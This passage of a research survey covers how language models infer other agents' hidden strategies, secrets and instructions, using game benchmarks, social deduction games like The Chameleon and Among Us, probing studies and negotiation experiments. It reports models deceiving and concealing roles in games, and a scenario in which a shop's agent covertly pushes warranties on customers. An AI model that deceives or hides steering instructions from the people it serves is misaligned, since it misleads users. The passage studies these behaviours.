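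*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another explicit model of an opponent, a causal diagram that runs from what the opponent can see, through its supposed beliefs, to its action. After every action, a language model writes down what may have led to it. The system merges explanations that mean the same thing, counts how often each recurs, and deletes the rarest. To predict the next action, the model works through the diagram one link at a time. Cao and colleagues report that this works better than existing ways of prompting models to reason in several games. One weakness is that the model explains each action after seeing it, so an explanation it often repeats can survive the count without having predicted anything.

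These systems divide the work differently. In the table, "program" means ordinary software without a language model.

| System | Who proposes the candidates | Who judges how well they fit | Who updates the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, 2023 | Researchers | Planning algorithm for moves, language model for speech | Program |
| Gelpí and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Program |
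| Mangalindan and colleagues | Researchers | Language model | Language model module |
| Ma and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Program that counts wins |
| Jha and colleagues | Language model, as Python code | Program that runs the code | Program |
| Cao and colleagues | Language model, as a diagram | Language model | Program that counts explanations |

### Seventy-five hidden programs

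Rahmani and colleagues ran the largest test of whether models can infer a strategy from play. Each of the 75 target strategies is a program of 29 to 443 lines that a language model wrote for a programming tournament. They chose the 15 strongest of 40 programs in each of five games, partly because weak programs often follow trivial rules, such as folding every poker hand.

The prober starts with a simple program that can play the game, and has five rounds to make it behave like the target. In each round:

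1. It receives records of the target playing 20 opponents, with every situation and every move.
2. It also sees where its own current program would have moved differently.
3. It can use up to 30 commands to analyse the records and edit its program. It may also write up to five test opponents and watch the target play them.
4. It submits the revised program.

To score the submission, the researchers take the situations s_1 to s_T from new games of the target and ask both programs for a move in each. Because the target alone determines how these games go, one early mistake by the prober's program doesn't lead to a different game. The action distance D is the average difference between the two moves:

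D = (1/T) × the sum of d(prober's move in s_t, target's move in s_t) for t = 1 to T

The main score is the fractional reduction in distance, 1 − D_best / D_start, where D_start is the distance for the simple program and D_best is the distance for the best of the five submissions. If the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.15, the prober has reduced it by 70%.

The difference d between two moves depends on the game. The last column of the table gives the reduction for the best setup tested, which was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

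| Game | How the difference between two moves is measured | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0 for the same direction, 1 for any other | 81% |
| Halite | Share of map cells that get different commands | 82% |
| Poker | 1 if only one of the two folds, otherwise the difference in bet size on a logarithmic scale | 87% |
| RoboCode | Average difference over five controls, such as speed and firepower | 74% |
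| RobotRumble | For each robot, 0.5 for the right type of action in the wrong direction, 1 for the wrong type | 89% |

In poker, for instance, if a player with 1,000 chips bets 90 instead of 100, the distance between the two actions is 0.015. Checking instead of betting 100 gives a distance of 0.67, and folding gives 1.

In the main comparison, twelve models used a basic tool with only a command line and closed between 34% (gpt-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the distance. These figures understate what models could do at the time. When GPT-5.5 moved from the basic tool to Codex at the same low effort, its average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.12. High effort lowered it to 0.08, which corresponds to closing 83% of the distance.

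Even so, the models rarely recovered a whole strategy. In the main comparison, each model closed at least 99% of the distance on at most 7 of the 75 targets. GPT-5's remaining distance in BattleSnake was 0.15, so its program still chose a different direction from the target in about one situation out of seven. The scores also count only the best of five submissions. Depending on the model, the last submission was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of targets, so scoring that one instead would give lower results.

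Stronger players were not noticeably harder to reconstruct (the correlation between playing strength and difficulty was only 0.10). An effective strategy can apparently still be regular enough to copy.

In a separate tournament, five models wrote programs to beat the targets. They won more often when they could read reconstructions of the targets' code than when they knew only the rules, and they won most often when they could read the real code. Weaker models gained the most. The tournament used only the five best-reconstructed targets in each of four games, so it doesn't show how useful a typical reconstruction would be.

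### Watching and testing

A prober with passive access can only watch, while one with active access can also set up its own tests. Rahmani and colleagues tested four models under both conditions. The table shows the average remaining distance, so lower is better.

| Model | Watching only | Watching and test opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
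| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The researchers report that test opponents helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, although their published averages show an improvement in at most 15. The average gain across all 20 was 0.013, and stronger models accounted for most of it.

Even the gain for DeepSeek is uncertain, because each model played each target only once. Its largest improvement was in Halite, where repeated runs of another model on the same targets gave very inconsistent results. In poker, DeepSeek's average fell from 0.12 to 0.05, but one complete failure among the 15 runs without test opponents would produce a gap of that size and spread.

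Testing helped only a little here, even though one good question can replace many poor ones. The probers had already watched 100 matches, so there was less left to find out. They also had to write each test as a working program. GPT-5 designed a careful snake that would survive for a long time and so put the target in many different situations. GPT-5.4 mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing, which can only show how the target behaves when nobody interferes with it.

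A buyer's agent will usually see one conversation rather than 100. Most of its evidence will then come from its own questions, so their quality matters more than it did here.

Revising one program repeatedly worked better than choosing among several. Rahmani and colleagues tried a method modelled on ROTE, in which the prober writes five candidate programs and a formula picks the one that best fits the records. GPT-5's average distance was 0.23 with this method and 0.15 with repeated revision and testing. However, the five candidates came from a single round of records, so the difference reflects the benefit of gathering more evidence and correcting mistakes as much as any weakness of the formula.

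### Counting moves in rock-paper-scissors

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a task that looks easier, because the model only has to pick each player's strategy from a list. Sixteen of the strategies choose moves with fixed frequencies, such as 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Three react to the other player's last move by copying it, beating it or losing to it. The models saw 100 to 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two players, at most one of whom was reactive.

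All seven model setups, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were less accurate at identifying players who chose moves at fixed frequencies after 1,000 rounds than after 100, and nearly all also did worse on the reactive players. A simple program that picked the strategy under which the moves were most probable was right every time.

The program's perfect score at 100 rounds is surprising. If players drew their moves at random, a player who chooses 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors would look more like one of two similar players on the list roughly a fifth of the time. The sequences may have matched their intended frequencies unusually closely. At 1,000 rounds, such mix-ups should almost never happen, so they don't explain the models' failure there.

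All seven models were also less accurate on average with players who react to earlier moves than with players who choose moves at fixed frequencies, and the difference was significant for every model except GPT-5. Statistically, the reactive players are easier to identify. Somebody who copies the last move makes the predicted move every time, while a random player would do so a third of the time, so ten rounds favour copying by 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. But a model has to compare each move with the one before it to detect copying, because a count of rocks, papers and scissors doesn't show the order of moves.

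Wang and colleagues found that models can match a player's mix of moves without identifying the player's strategy. They had four of the setups name the strategies and then continue the game. In 42% of the 282 cases where a model named the wrong strategy, its continuation still had almost the same proportions of the three moves as the real player's. An observer who checked only the proportions would have concluded that the model understood the player.

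Results on this task probably understate what a model with tools could do, because the models had to count long sequences in text. A model that can run code, like those in RevengeBench, could write the simple program itself.

### An opponent with beliefs of its own

In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), the targets learn about the prober as they play, whereas the strategies discussed so far do not depend on what the target thinks of the prober. The game is a simple form of hide-and-seek in which both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

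Some opponents follow simple rules, such as repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss. Others keep a belief about what the prober will do. A level-0 opponent estimates how often the prober picks each place. A level-1 opponent assumes that the prober is a level-0 learner and tries to stay a step ahead, and a level-2 opponent allows for a prober that reasons like level 1. Since the researchers know the update rules exactly, they can score three things separately:

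- **Payoff:** how many points the model wins.
- **Prediction:** how close its forecast is to the real probability that the opponent will pick a given place.
- **Belief:** how close it comes to what the opponent currently expects the model to do.

In live play, each model played each opponent in 20 matches of 50 rounds. Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, scored 48 out of 50 in every match in one role against the opponent that repeats winning choices and switches after losses. Against the level-2 opponent, it averaged −13 as seeker and −16 as hider. Random choices would have averaged zero, so this opponent predicted the model better than the model predicted it. A version of Google's Gemma 4 that reasons before answering scored 44 as hider against the first opponent and about −2 against level 2, which is no better than chance.

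A good payoff doesn't require an accurate prediction. If the opponent has a 55% chance of picking the left place, a seeker that forecasts 95% still makes the right choice. Training a small Qwen model on good moves raised its payoff against level-2 opponents in both roles, but its reports of the opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than always answering 50%.

Xie and colleagues then used recorded matches to find out where GPT-5.4 has trouble. When they gave it the opponent's exact update rules, it calculated the opponent's next move probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases, so it could do the arithmetic. Without the rules, its typical error (root mean square) in reporting the opponent's belief was 16 percentage points, whereas always answering 50% would have given an error of 11 points. Its error in forecasting the opponent's move was 24 points. A small predictor had an error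 of 14 points using the same observations, so the histories did contain usable information, though the predictor had the advantage of being trained on other matches.

Next, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the belief with the correct one. GPT-5.4 then chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%), and its forecasts also improved. The decisions came from six recorded ten-round matches, not from live play.

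The correct belief also reveals much of the answer. If a hider expects the seeker to go left, it will lean towards the right, so GPT-5.4 needed only one step to conclude that the seeker should go right. The result shows that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief but has difficulty inferring one from the history. A small Qwen model trained to forecast moves had the same difficulty. Its typical error was 11 points when the prompt described the kind of opponent and its settings, and 23 points when the model had to infer them.

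Asking a model to describe its opponent helped only sometimes. In live play, GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per match as hider against level 2 when it had to state the opponent's strategy, likely move and best reply before choosing. The requirement made no clear difference when it played seeker. With a similar format, Qwen2.5 32B lost about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against the simple opponent, although its two sets of matches also differed in other ways, including some of the instructions. Stating a theory of the opponent may hurt a weaker model if the theory is wrong and the model acts on it.

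### From a fixed program to an instruction in words

RevengeBench shows that models can often reconstruct much of a strategy, but its targets are fixed programs, which are much easier to reconstruct than a shop's agent. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that these programs do not adapt, conceal their strategy or react to being tested.

A fixed program responds to the same situation in the same way, so a single mismatch shows that a reconstruction is wrong somewhere. By contrast, a language model with the instruction "protect our margins" may refuse a discount in one conversation and offer free delivery in the next. The prober then has to decide whether the difference comes from the instruction, the customer's wording or chance. Comparing the behaviour is also harder. Two snakes either turn the same way or they don't, but there is no obvious way to measure how much "I'm afraid our prices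 are fixed" differs from "Let me see what I can do".

Testing can also change the target's behaviour. In RevengeBench, a test opponent puts the program in a new situation but doesn't change its rule. A shop's agent, however, reads the buyer's questions before it replies. After three questions about discounts, it may conclude that the customer is a haggler and treat them differently, so the prober learns how it treats hagglers rather than customers in general. The hide-and-seek results suggest that adaptation can matter a lot, since models that almost always beat a simple fixed rule performed at or below chance against an opponent that was modelling them.

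An instruction may in one respect be easier to infer than a program, because it is often a single sentence with an ordinary commercial purpose, and a language model has some idea of what shop owners want. The prober may also be able to predict how a model would act on an instruction by imagining that it had received the same instruction. ROTE's success with household agents is some evidence that an agent's behaviour can be predicted when its task is stated in words, but those agents were openly trying to clean.

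Concealment weakens the evidence in step 3, sometimes drastically. Suppose ordinary shop agents mention the warranty unasked in 10% of conversations, and agents told to push it do so in 90%. If an agent has been told to push it, an observer who starts undecided will need about four conversations on average to become 99% sure. If the owner also tells the agent to be subtle, and it mentions the warranty in only 20% of conversations, the observer will need about a hundred.

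## Secrets and hidden roles in conversation games

A bicycle shop's agent may have a secret to keep, but it still has to tell customers about the bicycles. Some party games create the same conflict in a form researchers can score. The players have to talk, but an opponent also learns from whatever they tell their allies.

### A round of the Chameleon

In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had language models play The Chameleon, mostly in groups of four. Everyone sees a list of 16 words, and three of the players also know which word is the secret. The fourth player, the chameleon, doesn't know the secret, and the other three don't know who the chameleon is. In random order, each player says one word related to the secret, and then all of them vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they pick the wrong player. If they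 pick the chameleon, it gets one guess at the secret word and still wins if it guesses correctly. The informed players therefore have to identify the chameleon without giving away the secret.

In one game, the list consisted of historical periods and the secret was the industrial revolution. The four players said "Factory", "Steam", "Textiles" and "Coal" in turn. GPT-4.1 was the third player and knew the secret. The first player was probably not the chameleon, because a chameleon who had heard no clues would have needed luck to say "Factory". But a chameleon who had heard "Factory" could easily have said "Steam" or "Coal". GPT-4.1 voted for the second player, though the clues hardly distinguish the second from the fourth. Even a correct vote would probably not have won the game, since the Victorian era was the only other period on the list that fits the clues well.

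"Metal" would have been a safer clue, because it also fits the Bronze Age and the Iron Age. But a chameleon could have said "Metal" by luck, so it would have done less to show that the speaker knew the secret. (The player who gives the hints in Decrypto, the code game of Lupu and colleagues, faces the same trade-off.)

### How much to give away

Karabag and colleagues analysed the game for N players and K words. They assumed that the informed players agree on a strategy beforehand, and that the chameleon knows the strategy but not the secret. A strategy sets the probability of each clue for each possible secret.

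The simplest strategy is to reveal nothing. The players say "history" whatever the period is, and all vote for whoever spoke first. That player is the chameleon with probability 1/N, and the chameleon's blind guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, so the informed players win with probability

(1/N) × (K − 1)/K

For four players and 16 words, this is 23%.

A concealing strategy stays close to this one by using nearly the same clues for every secret. Formally, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clue probabilities for any two secrets is at most a small number α. This divergence measures how strongly an average clue favours the true secret over the other one. The chameleon can pick a word from the list at random and give a clue for it. Its clue will hardly stand out, so the voters do little better than chance:

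win rate ≤ 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × √((K − 1)α/K)

(The paper divides the second term by N once more, but its proof loses a factor of N when it sums over the players.)

A revealing strategy uses clearly different clues for different secrets. For every pair of secrets, the differences in clue probabilities add up to at least α, where 0 would mean identical clues and 2 would mean that the two secrets never share a clue. The chameleon compares the possible secrets in pairs and looks for the one whose expected clues best match those it heard. Each additional player supplies another clue, so the chance of a wrong guess falls exponentially:

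win rate ≤ 6(K − 1) × exp(−(N − 1)α²/8)

This limit follows from the steps of the proof, which don't support the steeper decline the paper states. With 16 words, the formula gives more than 100% for groups of fewer than ten, so evidence that revealing strategies fail in a game of four has to come from the experiments.

The best strategy in the paper is a compromise in which each clue rules out an equal share of the original list and leaves the remaining words equally likely. With four players and 15 words, the clues leave 12, 9, 6 and finally 3 words. The chameleon also has to rule out three words, and because it doesn't know the secret word, it may rule that word out and expose itself. The informed players win at least 33% of these games, compared with 23% if they reveal nothing. However, the strategy requires clues that stand for exact sets of words, which ordinary vocabulary can only approximate.

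### How the models played

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 games for each pairing of models and discarded the invalid ones, which made up as much as 17% of a pairing's games. The table shows the games in which the same model played all four roles.

| Model | Chameleon identified | Secret guessed after identification | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
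| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

All six models identified the chameleon more often than the 25% expected from random votes. The paper calls this a high probability of success, which is too generous. When GPT-5 was the chameleon, only other copies of GPT-5 among the informed players identified it more than half the time, and Qwen3 identified it in just 23% of games.

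The informed players then lost nearly all of this advantage because they had given away the secret. GPT-5 caught the chameleon in 64% of games, which would have given it a 60% win rate if the chameleon had guessed blindly, but it didn't win a single game. Every model would have won more often by revealing nothing. The models could have done this without agreeing on a strategy and while still following their instructions to give a word related to the secret. "History" is related to every historical period, and random votes find the chameleon as often as an agreement to vote for the first player.

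Win rate is also a poor measure of how well models infer hidden roles and secrets. Qwen3 was the worst at identifying the chameleon but won most often, because its opponent was another copy of Qwen3, which was also the worst at guessing the secret as the chameleon. When GPT-5 played the chameleon instead, Qwen3's win rate fell to 2%.

GPT-4.1 could guess the secret about 85% of the time from the first informed player's word alone, and about 95% from all three. When the secret was Machu Picchu, on a list of world wonders, Llama's informed players said "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru", and "Inca" alone was enough to identify it. Later clues revealed much less, even when the researchers showed them first. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models may notice how much the group has revealed and become more careful. Another possibility is that the first player had already used the most obvious word.

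Larger groups did not clearly make Llama worse at spotting the chameleon. It identified the chameleon 68% of the time with three players and 27% with eight, but both rates are about twice what random votes would achieve.

### Good inference or poor concealment

The chameleon is a prober with a list of 16 candidates, and correct guesses in 71% to 100% of cases look like excellent inference. But some of the credit belongs to the informed players for choosing such helpful clues. To check how revealing the clues were, Karabag and colleagues also guessed the secret without a language model, using only counts of web search results. For each word w on the list, they calculated

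(results that contain both the clue and w) / (results that contain w)

and multiplied these fractions over all the clues. This is Bayes' rule with equal priors and very rough likelihoods. After a single clue from GPT-4o, the word with the highest score was the secret about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for a blind guess, and further clues hardly improved on this. GPT-4o itself guessed 87% of the secrets after hearing all the clues. So a count of which words tend to appear together, with no understanding of the game, got almost half as many right.

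The researchers also made Llama's informed players more secretive while leaving the chameleon unchanged. Telling the informed players to be as cryptic as possible reduced the identified chameleon's correct guesses from 86% to 68%. Steering, which directly adjusts the informed players' internal activity, reduced them to 48%. The clues for Machu Picchu became "Mountain", "Fog" and "Terrain". The 48% comes from only about 21 games, but the drop is large, and it reflects a change in the informed players rather than in the chameleon's ability.

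However, Llama's players got worse at identifying the chameleon when steered toward secrecy, succeeding in only 21% of games, down from 44%. As a result, their win rate rose only from 6% to 11%. If they had still identified the chameleon in 44% of games, they would have won about 23%. Qwen3's steered players still identified the chameleon about 40% of the time, and their win rate rose from 11% to 18%. Even so, both models would have done better by revealing nothing.

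The same problem arises in any test of whether a buyer's agent can infer a shop's instructions. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time against a shop's agent that talks too freely may do far worse against one whose owner has taken care to hide its instructions. An experimenter can separate the buyer's agent's skill from the shop's agent's carelessness by varying how secretive the shop's agent is, and by checking how well a crude method such as the search counts would do.

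### Scoring inference separately from winning

In hidden-role games, some players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them. A player who correctly identifies a traitor still has to persuade the others, and may lose because they vote badly. A player may also win without inferring anything, because the traitor made a mistake. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester to one of these games, a character who wins by being voted out and so depends entirely on the other players misreading it. Only DeepSeek learned to look suspicious without seeming to do it deliberately.

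*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that measures accusations separately from results. Five players go on missions together. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Only defectors learn the other players' roles. The players take turns secretly playing cards that help or harm the mission, then see all the cards in shuffled order and discuss who played what. At the end, the cooperators can accuse one player by majority vote. The evidence is deliberately unreliable. Even five cooperators who play perfectly have about a 9% chance of playing three harmful cards in a mission through bad luck.

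The researchers ran over 1,000 games with 12 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, under ten different stories such as a hospital and an insurance company. They scored each cooperator's choice according to the number of other players n and the number of defectors d among them:

- **Accusing a defector:** n/d
- **Accusing a cooperator:** −(1 + d/n)
- **Accusing nobody:** 1 − 2d/n

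With four other players and one defector, these come to 4, −1.25 and 0.5. The models averaged between about 1.1 and 1.7. If there had always been one defector and the models had always accused somebody, these averages would mean they were right roughly 45% to 56% of the time, compared with 25% for a random accusation. This is only a rough guide because the number of defectors varied.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser but ranked eleventh of the 12 models in overall skill, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first. The overall ranking combines performance in both roles, and Gemini chose to defect in 80% of its missions, compared with 5% for Claude. A model that is good at identifying defectors could therefore still rank low if it often plays the defector and does so badly.

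Olson and colleagues also found that models with better accusation scores tended to be better at sabotage. If that holds generally, the agents best at inferring others' instructions may also be the ones whose own instructions are hardest to infer. But the finding comes from 12 models, and Claude's ranking as the best defector is based on a small and unusual set of missions. About nine in ten of its defections came in two of the ten stories, a fantasy adventure and one about a criminal gang in which the defector sides with undercover police.

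In the game Among Us, crewmates do jobs around a spaceship while impostors secretly kill them, and everybody meets to discuss whom to eject. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play more than 8,700 games and asked them directly what they believed at fixed points in the meetings. When different models played each other, ratings based on wins correlated strongly with the crewmates' skill at detecting impostors (0.81), but only weakly with the impostors' skill at deceiving (0.22). Win rate can therefore be a reasonable measure of how well a crewmate infers hidden roles, but a nearly useless measure of how well an impostor deceives.

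In games where copies of one model played both sides, models that were better at detecting impostors tended to do worse as impostors (a correlation of −0.62). This is probably the same effect that helped Qwen3 in the Chameleon, because a model that plays against itself faces opponents exactly as perceptive as it is. The crewmates' accuracy in ejecting impostors was 21.6 percentage points lower without a debate in set stages.

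Another Among Us study, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026), found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright. Over 1,100 games, they did this more under pressure, but it rarely helped them win. Here too, a win rate would not show how well the impostors had hidden their role.

### Merlin's problem

Avalon combines hidden roles with the Chameleon's conflict over what to reveal. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the traitors are and has to steer the other loyal players away from them. But if the loyal side succeeds, the traitors can still win by guessing who Merlin is, so it is risky for Merlin to give obvious hints.

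*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* reports that the largest reasoning models play Avalon well but need a lot of computation, and that smaller models trained to imitate them do much worse. The study therefore uses a separate probabilistic model to infer which side each player is likely to be on, while the language model handles the conversation. This combination was competitive with much larger models. As in Gelpí and colleagues' experiments with restaurant choices, smaller models benefit when a program updates beliefs for them.

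Two people with the same role can play it differently, and *InMind* (2025) tests whether models can pick up an individual's style of reasoning. It uses 30 recorded Avalon games between people, with notes on the players' strategies at each stage. The models had trouble following a player's reasoning over time and adapting to changes in strategy.

The most recent games suggest that models have become better at both hiding their roles and detecting those of others. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which an evil team protects a Demon that kills a player each night, while the good team tries to execute the Demon by daily votes. Patel describes evil teams that improvise convincing bluffs together and good teams that expose them by reasoning, though he still sees weaknesses in long-term strategy. He rates the models' deception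 more highly than Mirakhor does, whose measure of deceptive skill was below zero for every model that played against itself. However, the two used different games, and evil players in Clocktower know their teammates from the start, which makes it easier to coordinate a false story. If models are getting better at concealment as well as inference, a model that is better at probing other agents will not necessarily find it easier to infer what they are hiding.

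## Acting on what has been inferred

Suppose the buyer's agent has worked out that the shop's agent has been instructed to sell warranties. It still has to use this knowledge, perhaps by offering to take the warranty in exchange for faster delivery. A poor deal doesn't show whether the buyer's agent missed the instruction or failed to use it. Asking the agent doesn't fully settle the question, because a model may have information it doesn't report. Forming an estimate, stating it and acting on it are separate steps, and a model can fail at any of them. The belief-action gap is a failure at the last step, when a model doesn't choose the action its own estimate implies.

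Llama 2 70B showed such a gap in rock-paper-scissors, while GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek had more trouble forming the estimate than using it.

### Reading an estimate from inside the model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured all three steps in the same games. To measure the estimate itself, they used linear probes. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up:

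estimate = W × h + b

The researchers trained W and b on games where they knew the right answer, leaving the language model unchanged, then tested the probe on new games. They took h from the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, so any information the probe found there was available for the choice. They got the stated estimate by giving the model the same information and asking it directly.

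They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, on three games:

- **A repeated matrix game.** Two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed, hidden probability.
- **A simplified poker.** Three players each get one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The opponents' cards are hidden.
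- **The Chameleon.** Either the secret word or the chameleon's identity is hidden, depending on the player's role.

The models had five things to estimate, because in the matrix game the researchers also asked for the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated estimates for everything except the secret word. The researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for the word, so they compared the hidden state with the model's own representation of each candidate word. The result for the secret word is therefore weak evidence of what the models had worked out.

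The comparison favours the probes somewhat. They learned from hundreds or thousands of games labelled with the right answers, while the models had to state their estimates without any examples. If a model's estimates were always too high, its statements would be wrong, but the probe would learn to correct the error. A fairer test would have trained a similar correction for the stated estimates.

### Where the estimates go wrong

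The probes' estimates were less accurate when inferring the opponent's behavior took several steps of reasoning. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt described two possible opponents, for example one who plays A 28% of the time and one who plays it 63% of the time, and the model had to work out which one it was facing. For the larger models, the probes were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each possible opponent played differently in "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the prompt gave only a payoff table for each opponent, so the model had to calculate how each would play, accuracy sometimes fell nearly to chance.

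The models also seem to remember some moves in a game better than others. After 15 rounds, probes learned to read the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's hidden state much faster than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and cheating in the middle. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a move that is harder to read from the hidden state could still count fully towards the model's estimate of how often the opponent plays A.

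A comparison with Bayes' rule gives stronger evidence of a problem. With the two opponents above, every A should multiply the odds in favor of the second opponent by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. The researchers measured how closely changes in the models' estimates correlated with the changes the rule requires. For the probes' estimates, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix game, and by the third turn in poker and the Chameleon. Llama's changes were about the right size early in the matrix game but too small later. The models' stated estimates also drifted from the rule, so the probes can't be the only cause. A buyer's agent with this weakness would form an early idea of the shop's instructions and then give too little weight to later evidence against it.

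### From the estimate to the move

For the matrix game, Sobotka and colleagues calculated that each model would have received a higher payoff in about 95% of games if it had always played the best reply to the probe's estimate.

That figure includes even tiny gains. The researchers calculated the model's payoff from the probabilities it gave to A and B, so a model that gave the better action a 99% probability could still improve. The size of the loss is more informative. On a scale from 0 for random play to 100 for perfect play, Llama scored 34, and the best reply to the probe's estimate would have scored between 97 and 98. The best reply also had a higher payoff when the researchers assumed that the model always took its most probable action.

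Some of this loss comes from a preference for the label A rather than from strategy. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B, even if the estimate clearly favoured that action. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' moves considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The researchers also tried steering the models towards a particular belief by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state. In the matrix game, this moved the models' play in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, it had almost no effect on gpt-oss.

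### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

As in the false-belief experiments, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. The probe may even do the inference itself, because the hidden state contains traces of the opponent's past moves and a probe could learn to count them.

Sobotka and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They trained the same kind of linear predictor directly on the moves and payoffs in the prompt, and it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or identifying which of two opponents Llama was facing. The probe did better, so Llama must have computed some of this information itself. A more complex probe showed the same decline as the reasoning got longer, which suggests that the linear probe's simplicity didn't cause the decline. The information also remained readable in the later layers, where the model forms its choice.

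But the 95% figure depends on the estimate of how often the opponent plays A, which the predictor trained on raw moves made almost as well as the probe. The probe may therefore be doing little more than counting moves here. If so, the payoff result shows that the prompt contained enough evidence for much better play, but it doesn't show that the model had formed a good estimate and ignored it.

The researchers reply that they define a belief as the estimate a probe can read at the moment of choice, whether or not the model uses it. This definition is consistent, but it makes their claim weaker than "the model knew and did not act". Their better reply is that the same gap appears when the model states its estimate itself, with no probe involved.

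A model can also act well without the estimate of its opponent that researchers are looking for. In a variant of the test where the prompt always included payoffs, Llama chose the best reply to the true opponent 94% of the time when it had only the two payoff tables to go on. It did better in this version than in the easier ones, even though the probes had the most trouble identifying the opponent in this version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

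The gap is smaller in newer models, at least in simple games. The researchers couldn't probe closed models, so they compared each model's play with its stated estimates. For GPT-5.4 mini, playing the best reply to its stated estimate would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, generally stated more accurate estimates, drifted more slowly from Bayes' rule and mostly lacked the letter bias. The study has no payoff comparison for these two, so it doesn't show how much written reasoning reduces the gap.

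### A trade that depends on knowing the other side

In a matrix game, an agent can turn its estimate of the other agent's instructions into a move with one short calculation. Negotiation takes more work, because the other side's secret is usually a set of preferences and a reservation value, and the negotiator has to use them to find an exchange that suits both sides.

Suppose the buyer's agent and the shop's agent have agreed on a price for the bicycle, with delivery next week and no warranty. Delivery tomorrow would be worth $40 more to the buyer and would cost the shop $10. An extended warranty would cost the buyer $30 but be worth only $20 to them, and the shop would make $25 on it. The table shows what each side gains or loses compared with the basic deal.

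| Change to the deal | Buyer | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery tomorrow | +$40 | −$10 |
| Warranty | −$10 | +$25 |
| Both | +$30 | +$15 |

If the buyer's agent asks for faster delivery and offers nothing, the shop's agent should refuse. If the buyer's agent knows that the shop wants to sell warranties, it can propose faster delivery and a warranty together, and both sides gain. If it also knows the shop's reservation value, it can ask for another $14 off the price and leave the shop only $1 better off than before.

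But the same knowledge can lead to a bad deal. An agent loses $10 if it realises the shop wants to sell warranties and buys one to be agreeable.

### Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted

Language models often make this mistake when they know the other side's preferences. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own private weights for these terms. In some conditions, an agent also got a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on how to exploit them. Scores run from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal deal). Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations.

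| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that knowing the buyer's preferences helped the seller.

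The buyer's gain is also less certain than it looks, because the scores are averages over completed deals and more negotiations failed when the seller had the list. If failed negotiations count as 0, the buyer's average hardly changes (0.57 to 0.56), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. In a repetition with DeepSeek-R1, failures were about equally common with and without the list. There, the buyer gained even with failures counted as 0, and the seller again didn't benefit.

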